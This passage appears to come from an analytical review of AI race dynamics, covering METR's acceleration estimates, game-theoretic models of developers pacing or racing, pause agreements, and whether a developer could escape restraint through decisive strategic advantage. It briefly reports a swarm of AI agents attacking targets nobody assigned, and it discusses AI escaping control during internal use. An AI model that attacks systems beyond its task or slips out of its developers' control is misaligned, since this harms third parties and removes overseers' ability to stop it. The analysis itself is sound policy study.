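One plan comes fairly close to this minimum. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, while its computing power quadruples. It can then follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This meets both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers would get no computing power for 30 months. The plan also assumes that what the developer learns early will still help protect much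 stronger systems later. If half of that knowledge lost its value by then, safety research would have to be more productive than the scenario assumes.

A ceiling on the monthly hazard doesn't cap the total risk. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe without breaking the rule. The 8% figure is lower because the hazard in that plan reaches the ceiling only at the end. Gan also assumes that the developer obeys the rule, but the yardstick is meant to assess whether it would.

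### How fast capability is growing

The most detailed evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark index behind this estimate gives 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

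METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

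Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments, and that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally reported a factor of 12.

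If the gain in the running example doubled with each fixed amount of capability progress, the wait would fall from 3.3 years to 2.4 at 1.4 times the old pace, and to 1.7 at twice the old pace. Further acceleration would shorten it again, and forecasters disagree about how likely that is. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 unless developers deliberately slow down. Gan's takeoff period ends when AI reaches that level. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason they brought their forecasts forward.

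*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) is more cautious about what happens after AI research becomes fully automated. Progress would keep accelerating only if each better AI did enough extra research to produce a still better one, even without faster growth in computing power. The recent speed-up counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already severely limits research. Davidson thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later, so the evidence for continued acceleration is real but far from overwhelming.

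### From benchmarks to gain and danger

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that an AI completes half the time. The time horizon's doubling time is not necessarily close to d, so it may not be a good value to use for d in the formula.

Long time horizons are hard to measure. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, which equals more than a year of progress at the four-month doubling time in METR's original chart.

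Each doubling of the time horizon also does not represent an equal advance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer's profit could rise with the difficulty of the tasks its AI can complete, with their length, or with neither.

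Benchmarks also favour work that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's updated measurements, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

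The gap may be large in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, both measures would have the same doubling time. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. Four months of data from one company are too little to show whether the gap is widening in general, and Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, has not published comparable figures.

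Even a perfect measure of useful work would not measure the private gain, since customers may value each further improvement less. Revenue is a closer measure, but it leaves out costs and covers much more than the next dangerous step. The 8-fold annual growth that Todd reports is a doubling every four months, which happens to match METR's original chart. In 2024, revenue took about seven months to double.

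Danger can also grow at a different rate from capability. In Gan's scenario, each unit of capability gained at the end is nine times as dangerous as one gained at the start, and faster progress multiplies the monthly hazard by another 28. The factor of nine is an assumption that no benchmark can confirm. Real systems can also improve quickly while the risk stays low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, although METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

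## When developers can choose to slow down

The growth rates above describe developers going as fast as they can, but developers can choose their speed, and in autumn 2026 some of them called for a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capability should grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He cited the recent acceleration in AI progress and the breach involving Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

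The leaders of several rival companies soon voiced support, but each company may still fear that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

### Two firms and a moving threshold

The firms in their model, described earlier, develop at speeds from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (top speed) and can change speed at any moment. One unit of capability is what a firm can develop in a year at top speed. The safety threshold advances at speed g, so at g = 0.5 a year of safety progress makes another six months' worth of top-speed development safe. Until a disaster ends both firms' profits, each firm earns

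profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. For illustration, suppose α is 30% a year and β is 20%, so joint progress at top speed raises profits by 10% a year.

A firm's plan specifies its speed in every situation, where a situation is a combination of the two firms' capabilities and the position of the safety threshold. Two plans form an equilibrium if neither firm could gain in any situation by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. Economists call this a Markov perfect equilibrium when the plans depend only on the present situation.

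Fudenberg and Koh focus on two plans. Under the racing plan, a firm always develops at top speed. Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may go a little further, then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance at the same rate as safety.

### When pacing can last

The simplest case is a hazard that is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms pace, their profits grow by 5% a year without risk. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year until disaster strikes. Pacing therefore costs each firm five percentage points of growth, and both prefer it if racing brings a hazard of more than 5% a year. In general, the pacing plan is an equilibrium if

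effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

which in the example is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 a year. The effective hazard allows for dangers that grow with distance. It is the constant hazard that would leave racing firms with the same expected profit.

Below this level, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either one could race alone, face the same danger as in a joint race, and earn at least as much.

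A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. In the example, it loses half of its own 30% growth, or 15 percentage points. Only a leader has a reason to do this, since slowing the second-place firm doesn't affect the frontier. A leader facing a rival that always races will slow down only if the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, or 15% a year in the example. The last column of the table assumes a constant hazard.

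| Effective hazard | Which plans are equilibria | Chance of disaster within ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing | up to 39% |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing and pacing | 39% to 78% |
| Above 15% a year | Pacing | over 78% |

A hazard that is low by this standard can still be terrible for everyone else. At 4% a year, the two firms would race because they count only their own lost profits, even though the chance of disaster within ten years would be one in three.

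In the middle range, the firms can be stuck in a race that both would like to end. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Each firm's future profits are then worth 10 times its present annual profit if both pace, but only 6.7 times if both race. Neither firm can get the better outcome by pacing alone. Cooperation isn't always safe, though. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under conditions this example meets, the firms could earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing.

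Pacing also has to start in time, because a pause above the threshold leaves the existing danger in place until safety catches up. In the example, two evenly matched firms would wait if safety took less than 3.2 years to catch up. If it took longer, even firms following the pacing plan would keep racing.

The profit formula may make restraint look easier to sustain than it is. Racing adds the same percentage to profits at every level of capability, so the gain grows in proportion to the potential loss, and if pacing is worthwhile once, it stays worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh also consider other profit formulas, with each firm threatening to race forever if the other stops pacing. They prove that if the hazard is low enough for that threat to be believable, permanent pacing is possible only if it beats racing at every later level of capability. If the gain from racing eventually outgrew the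 potential loss, as the pessimistic argument claims, a promise to pace forever would fail today.

### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. With a constant hazard, both cutoffs fall towards zero as g approaches 1, so fast enough safety progress would rule out the racing plan.

That changes if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. When g is close to 1, a racing firm's distance above the threshold grows very slowly, so racing brings little extra profit but also little extra danger. Because both shrink together, racing can continue. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the example, again with a discount rate of 15%, to show how steeply the annual hazard must rise with each year's worth of top-speed development beyond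 the threshold.

| Speed of safety progress | Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard rises by at least | Racing is an equilibrium if it rises by at most |
|---|---|---|
| Half of top speed | 1.3 percentage points | 8.8 percentage points |
| Nine tenths of top speed | 0.7 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Almost top speed | 0.5 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |

If each extra year's worth of capability adds one percentage point to the annual hazard, racing remains an equilibrium at any rate of safety progress below top speed. Faster safety progress makes pacing an equilibrium too, but the firms would still have to move from racing to pacing.

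### What rivals cannot see

So far, each firm could see its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and deploy them after a fixed delay. A firm could then break a pacing arrangement and race unseen until the delay ended. With a six-month delay and g = 0.5, it would gain a three-month lead before its rival noticed, and keep that lead even if the rival then raced too.

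Pacing can withstand much longer delays when the hazard is higher. In the example, the longest tolerable delay is six months at a hazard of 5.5% a year, one year at 6% and almost six years at 10%. At 15% or more, any delay is tolerable. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. This version of the model assumes that a system is harmless until its developer deploys it, an assumption that is doubtful for AI that could escape control during internal use.

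Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking progress inside companies. Amodei made such evaluators the first of three steps towards pacing and committed Anthropic to that step without waiting for other companies. (The other steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide.) But a rival can respond only to what it learns, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress to avoid helping other developers. An evaluator would have to tell rivals how capable the hidden systems are without revealing how to build similar ones.

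### The prize for finishing first

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates two reasons why labs go faster than they would if they chose their speed together. Speed improves a lab's chance of winning the market. Each of the three labs also counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the other two bear the rest of the loss. The table shows Gan's takeoff scenario with these reasons removed one at a time.

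| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule if it is the first change made. If the labs already counted all the danger they added, removing the prize would close only another 39% of the original gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The prize and the uncounted danger reinforce each other, because a lab that counts a third of the danger needs only a third as much private gain to make speed worthwhile.

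The prize also matters less if AI is less dangerous. If a full-speed race brought a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, removing the prize would close an average of 44% of the gap. These figures also depend on the strength of the prize, which Gan sets so that labs race at the assumed speed. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Requiring more safety research reduces the risk much less than removing the pressure to race. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Racing labs would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research to 75% of their computing power, leaving none for customers. With a common rule on speed as well, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms get faster safety progress without giving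 anything up, so the model doesn't show this trade-off between safety research and serving customers.

Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint than Fudenberg and Koh, partly because labs in Gan's model choose one level of research for the whole takeoff and cannot change it when a rival speeds up or slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond at any moment, which makes pacing an equilibrium. Real labs can respond too, but only after they notice that a rival has changed pace.

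Even a common rule would achieve much less if foreign rivals limited how long the three labs could delay. If the labs could postpone the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best common level of research would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### How long an agreement can last

A longer delay requires an agreement between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop capability research but continue safety research, and their computing power keeps growing. About four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This help fades as the gap closes, so a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it cheated a year into the pause, it would need only 8.6 months, because it would have more computing power for the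 same work. The visible gap would be unchanged, but the leader would have less time to respond.

In Gan's example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a race at 1 and an undetected breakout at 3.2. If monitoring reveals a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of timely detection is at least 32%, since the cheat then expects

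0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

which is no better than keeping to the pause. Countries therefore don't need near-certain detection to deter cheating, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32%. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher in a pause than in a race, so each will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by up to that amount.

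| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.86 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | no |

The cost overtakes the gain after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. If the agreement committed the follower to as much safety research as the leader, the pause would be safer and therefore more valuable, and could last 25.5 months. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the limit would fall to 10.9 months. Closer rivals would also have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original cost of monitoring.

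All these dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, but the example is still useful because it shows that the means of breaking a pause can keep growing if the pause covers only capability. The AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China includes a five-year pause, far longer than any of the time limits in the example. Freezing computing power as well as capability would remove those limits, though inspectors would have to verify that freeze too.

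A follower that cheated from the start would overtake the leader's frozen system, but in Gan's scenario the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the end of the takeoff first. The follower is therefore tempted to cheat only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The leader's threat to restart may also not be believable if a race is dangerous enough. Gan's scenario gives a race between the countries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and at that risk the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after it caught the follower cheating. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race more survivable. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement would then work from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

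### A delay of six weeks

In November Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed laws to limit its pace. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Governments could block models that posed an unacceptable risk.

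Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

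By one estimate, the delay slowed capability much less than that. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, losing two or three days in six weeks is an average speed of about 0.94 of top speed. Keeping pace with a safety threshold that moved at half of top speed would have meant losing three weeks.

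This matters for the assumption that a firm has a single speed its rival can observe, because a company can halt its most visible activity while most of its progress continues. The estimate also makes the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a large sacrifice, since losing three days of progress reduces a company's lead only slightly. But the delay may have helped safety by improving security and alignment, which would raise the safety threshold. The estimate of two to three days covers only the effect on capability.

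Waiting periods could do more. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for capabilities research. Lifland expects that if it did this throughout the takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

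Lifland and Amodei disagree about how fast safety can advance. Amodei hopes that slowing down for a year or two would bring great benefits, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. In the earlier example, if slower safety progress meant that the threshold moved at a tenth of top speed instead of half, voluntary pacing would need an effective hazard of at least 9% a year instead of 5%. So if Lifland is right about safety, companies are less likely to slow down voluntarily.

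### Pausing alone

Anthropic's critics disagree about whether it should go further and stop without waiting for anyone else. In *Against SURA* (short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the writer Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the view that a safety-minded company must stop regardless of what its rivals do. He would prefer a global pause. Failing that, he thinks the most safety-minded companies should pause together for as long as their lead over the next company lasts, spend that time on alignment research, and release their systems just before the others catch up. A company that had stopped for good could not follow this plan.

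The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a pause need not be permanent. A company could stop capability research on terms it sets itself, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if no other developer paused. Moving staff to alignment could speed up safety work, but Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this benefit because its safety threshold moves at the same speed however many people work on safety.

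One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples illustrates what a temporary pause might cost. The leader is on the safety threshold with a small lead, and the hazard is in the range where racing and pacing are both equilibria. The leader slows to the speed of safety progress until its rival catches up. If the rival then races on, the leader does too, and its expected profits are 1.5% lower than if it had never slowed down. If the rival paces instead, the leader's profits are 7.3% higher, according to the same formulas. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will join in.

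This supports Irving, but only for a small lead. With a lead about three times as large, the leader would give up so much by slowing down that it would not be worthwhile, even if the rival was sure to slow down too. Alexander wants safety-minded companies to be as far ahead as possible, but in this model a large lead makes a profit-seeking company less willing to slow down. Alexander's plan therefore needs companies that care about more than profit, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

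Irving also points out that a conditional pause is harder in one way than an unconditional one, because a company would have to decide whether to resume based on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies are not used to doing. The model illustrates this difficulty, since a firm that is behind races to catch up under both plans, and the leader therefore learns whether its rival will pace only after losing its lead.

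The plan to use up a lead at the last moment is similarly ambiguous, because companies following it would look much like any others in a race until they were supposed to stop. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that the plan amounts to racing to beat less trustworthy rivals. In a reply quoted by Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander repeats that a general pause and then a pause among the most safety-minded companies come first, but accepts that those companies might fail to agree.

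Alexander favors waiting because researchers could then study systems on the brink of superintelligence. Amodei, discussing earlier calls for a pause, similarly compares alignment research on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold advances at the same speed at every level of capability, and safety research in Gan's baseline is equally productive throughout, so neither model includes the advantage of studying more capable systems. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a pause near the end even adds to the risk. The best time to stop depends on whether, as systems become more powerful, safety research improves faster than the danger during a pause grows.

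The models of pacing also assume that the danger is the same whichever firm leads. If a safety-minded company is less likely to cause a disaster, giving up its lead adds risk. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives the example of an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic goes fast and 60% if another company does. Suppose a general pause would raise the chance to 95%. Anthropic stopping for good would then be better only if it had at least a 57% chance of causing a general pause. If the other company were just as safe as Anthropic, any chance of causing one would be enough.

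## Can a developer grow beyond restraint?

If developers will not slow down by choice, someone else has to restrain them. So far, the developer in the running example has gone ahead because it was willing to risk the penalty. A stronger claim is that a developer that is capable enough would face no penalty, because nobody could impose one.

A developer can be beyond restraint in several ways. It may accept the penalty because it has more to gain. It may escape the penalty, for instance by hiding what it did or moving its assets abroad. Or it may be too strong for anyone to stop, even if everyone knows what it is about to do. A larger fine can deter a developer that finds the present one worth paying, but not one that will never pay. A government could still stop that developer in advance by cutting off its electricity, unless the developer was strong enough to resist.

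### Penalties that become harder to impose

The yardstick can include escape if e stands for the chance that someone manages to impose the penalty after a disaster. The developer then goes ahead when

G > q × e × min(H, B)

In the running example, e has been 100%. If e falls as the developer becomes more capable, the expected loss shrinks while the gain grows, so the developer goes ahead sooner. Apart from e, the table uses the example's numbers, with a gain that doubles each generation, and assumes that the harm always exceeds the penalty limit.

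| Penalty limit | Chance of imposing the penalty | Developer goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Stays at 100% | 4th doubling |
| Fixed | Halves every two generations | 3rd doubling |
| Fixed | Halves each generation | 2nd doubling |
| Doubles each generation | Stays at 100% | never |
| Doubles each generation | Halves every four generations | 14th doubling |
| Doubles each generation | Halves each generation | 4th doubling |

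A penalty limit that keeps pace with the gain restrains the developer permanently only if the penalty stays enforceable. Even a slow, steady decline in e eventually lets the gain catch up. If e fell to zero, any gain would be enough to put the developer beyond restraint, which is the strong claim.

However, a developer would suffer some losses even if nobody imposed them. Suppose it would lose $600 billion of its $1 trillion because customers and investors left after a disaster. Even if no court could penalize it, the developer would still expect to lose $60 billion, so it would hold back until the third doubling. The developer would find it just as hard to escape the harm from a disaster that killed its own staff.

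### A decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, in which an actor's technology and other strengths would allow it to dominate the whole world. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney explains how a small lead might grow into such an advantage. The first developer to automate AI research could use each system to build a better one and pull further ahead. It could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects and turn its lead into economic and eventually military strength. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts in *The free world must prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, that states with superintelligence will completely dominate states without it.

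Such an advantage depends on how strong everyone else is. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly suggest that a developer with level 30 AI might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. The strong claim is therefore better understood as being about a developer's lead over others than about its level of capability.

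A developer could avoid penalties with much less power than it would need to dominate the world, since it would only have to hold off those trying to restrain it. But even a decisive advantage might not protect it from all losses. Delaney distinguishes being able to win from being able to win with almost no losses. A country that could defeat a nuclear-armed rival might still lose some of its cities if a few of the rival's warheads survived, and that prospect could deter it from attacking.

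From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to take over the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that much of what keeps people from exploiting such an advantage would not stop an AI. For example, people are reluctant to bet everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it. The risk-neutral developer in the yardstick lacks this reluctance too. But the American monopoly may never have been decisive. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, notes that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it.

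### Those who restrain it grow stronger too

Governments and rivals will also have better AI, so a more capable developer won't necessarily be harder to restrain. In the main models in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), when both sides invest more in a conflict, the increase helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

One model concerns cyberattacks. Attacker and defender search the same software for flaws, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If there are N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, the attacker can expect to have

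A × (N − D) ÷ N

usable flaws. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the numbers rise and then fall:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

In a model of invasion, the attacker can mass its troops at a few points while the defender has to guard the whole border. Garfinkel and Dafoe give an example with ten points, each with room for a limited number of troops. The attacker breaks through a point only if it has more than twice the defender's force there. If each side has just enough troops to fill one point, the attacker gets 80% of its force across. If each has enough to fill five, the defender can half-fill all ten and no attackers get through.

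Growth eventually favours the defender in these models because a large enough defender can cover every opening, and a fully covered opening will hold. Full coverage probably wouldn't stop every missile, though. If a defender has one interceptor for each missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, then on average 20 out of 100 missiles get through, and 40 out of 200. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a missile defender could ever close every path, because its interceptors would start to get in each other's way. They think defenders might manage it against swarms of drones, but they aren't sure.

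A developer is the attacker if it tries to disable the government that regulates it, but the defender if that government tries to break into its data centres. Growth that favours defence would help protect both, so the developer would be less able to seize power but also harder to sabotage.

The models' main results also depend heavily on the assumption that both sides grow together. If a developer found 90 of the 100 flaws while its opponent found only 50, the developer would have 45 to use, far more than it could have at any level of effort that its opponent matched.

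AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues against the common view that rivals will restrain a leading developer. On that view, progress is gradual and spreads through trade and theft, and coalitions of slightly weaker projects can balance the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI companies' security is generally thought to reach only level two or three on a five-level scale, too low to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A leader that rushed ahead might also lose control of its own AI, and then no developer would hold the advantage.

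The best reply is that a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in capability if progress speeds up. A developer six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Theft can close such a gap only if the thief also has enough computing power to run what it steals.

### Chips, power and customers

A developer also depends on others for chips, electricity, staff, customers and the protection of a state, and they can withhold any of these. In a comment on Grace's discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that an economically dominant firm would be much more likely to have its own assets confiscated than to seize the world's assets.

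Christiano considered a team with a budget of $1 billion. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even at 10,000 times it would produce only a modest share of the world's output. Today's leading companies start from a stronger position. A developer with $60 billion in revenue already has about 0.06% of a $100 trillion world economy. If it grew tenfold a year, it would match the rest of the world in a little over three years. But governments could cut it off at any point in those three years, because it would need enormous amounts of equipment and electricity throughout.

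This dependence could end. Staff can refuse to take part in something reckless, but they lose that power if AI replaces them. Christiano also allowed that the resources that matter could change abruptly. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the main source of power, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely, especially if people communicated clearly about what was coming.

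States are harder to cut off than companies. A government that builds its own AI already has power stations and an army, so restraint would have to come mainly from abroad. But a government might not dare to shut down a company if the country's economy and defence relied on that company's AI.

### Acting before it is too late

Rivals who see a developer approaching the point where it can no longer be restrained have a reason to act before it gets there. Political scientists study this as preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still has a good chance of winning. War is puzzling at first sight, because it destroys things both sides value and some peaceful division should therefore leave both better off.

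As Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the obstacle is a commitment problem. The rising state can promise to keep to a fair division, but once it is stronger it will have an incentive to demand more, and nobody can enforce the promise. The declining state fights now, even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Better communication wouldn't help, since the problem remains even if the states understand each other perfectly.

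Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 a year. A war would give all of it to the winner but destroy 20% of its value. The declining state would have a 60% chance of winning today, but only 20% next year, when its rival will have better AI. If it fights today, it can expect 60% of 80, or 48 a year. If it waits, its rival will be able to expect 64 a year from a war and will demand at least that much to keep the peace. That would leave the declining state with at most 36, so it attacks today. Both states would prefer a permanent division of 58 for the declining state and 42 for the rival to a war today, from which they can expect 48 and 32, but the rival cannot guarantee that it would keep to that division.

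A formula from Powell (2006) covers such cases. If states care about the future almost as much as the present, a preventive war is worthwhile when

s × (1 − d) > d

where s is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. In the example, the left side is 32% and the right side is 20%. If war destroyed 30% of the prize, the declining state would attack only if its chance of winning was about to fall by more than 43 percentage points. If war destroyed half or more, no fall would be large enough.

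A full nuclear war would destroy more than half of almost anything worth dividing, so by this formula a nuclear-armed developer's rivals might let it pull ahead even if they knew exactly what would follow. They would have more reason to attack if they thought the developer's AI might kill everyone, a danger the formula leaves out. In either case, a preventive war would restrain a developer only by causing another disaster. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and finds a significant risk of such a war before any state builds superintelligence.

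One way out, Fearon suggests, is for the rising state to give away some of the sources of its new strength so that its rival has less to fear. This is why states in the European balance of power sometimes let others match their territorial gains. The leader in AI could similarly share its models or computing power, but then more actors would have dangerous technology.

### The threat of sabotage

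Sabotage does much less damage than war, so rivals might be more willing to use it. If an attack destroyed only 2% of the prize, Powell's formula would justify it for a shift of just over two percentage points. But the formula assumes that a victory is permanent, while saboteurs might have to strike repeatedly.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose basing deterrence on such attacks. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, any state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike. The possible attacks range from covert hacking to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already deterred in this way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that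 the threat of sabotage alone might make countries police themselves.

The yardstick shows what such a threat can do. A successful attack before the dangerous step cancels both the gain and the danger, and leaves the developer with its repair costs, L. If the attack succeeds with probability r, the developer in the running example tries to take the step when

G > q × B + L × r ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose repairs would cost $100 billion. The developer then needs a gain above $133 billion if r is 25%, above $200 billion if r is 50%, and above $1 trillion if r is 90%. A large enough gain would still tempt it, but nine out of ten attempts would fail when r is 90%.

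Delaney estimates the chance that Chinese sabotage would restrain the United States, assuming the United States leads in AI. China would have to expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%). It would then have to carry out attacks that set American AI back by at least six months (60%), and the United States would have to back down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%. These are personal judgements, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to succeed even if each of its parts is more likely than not.

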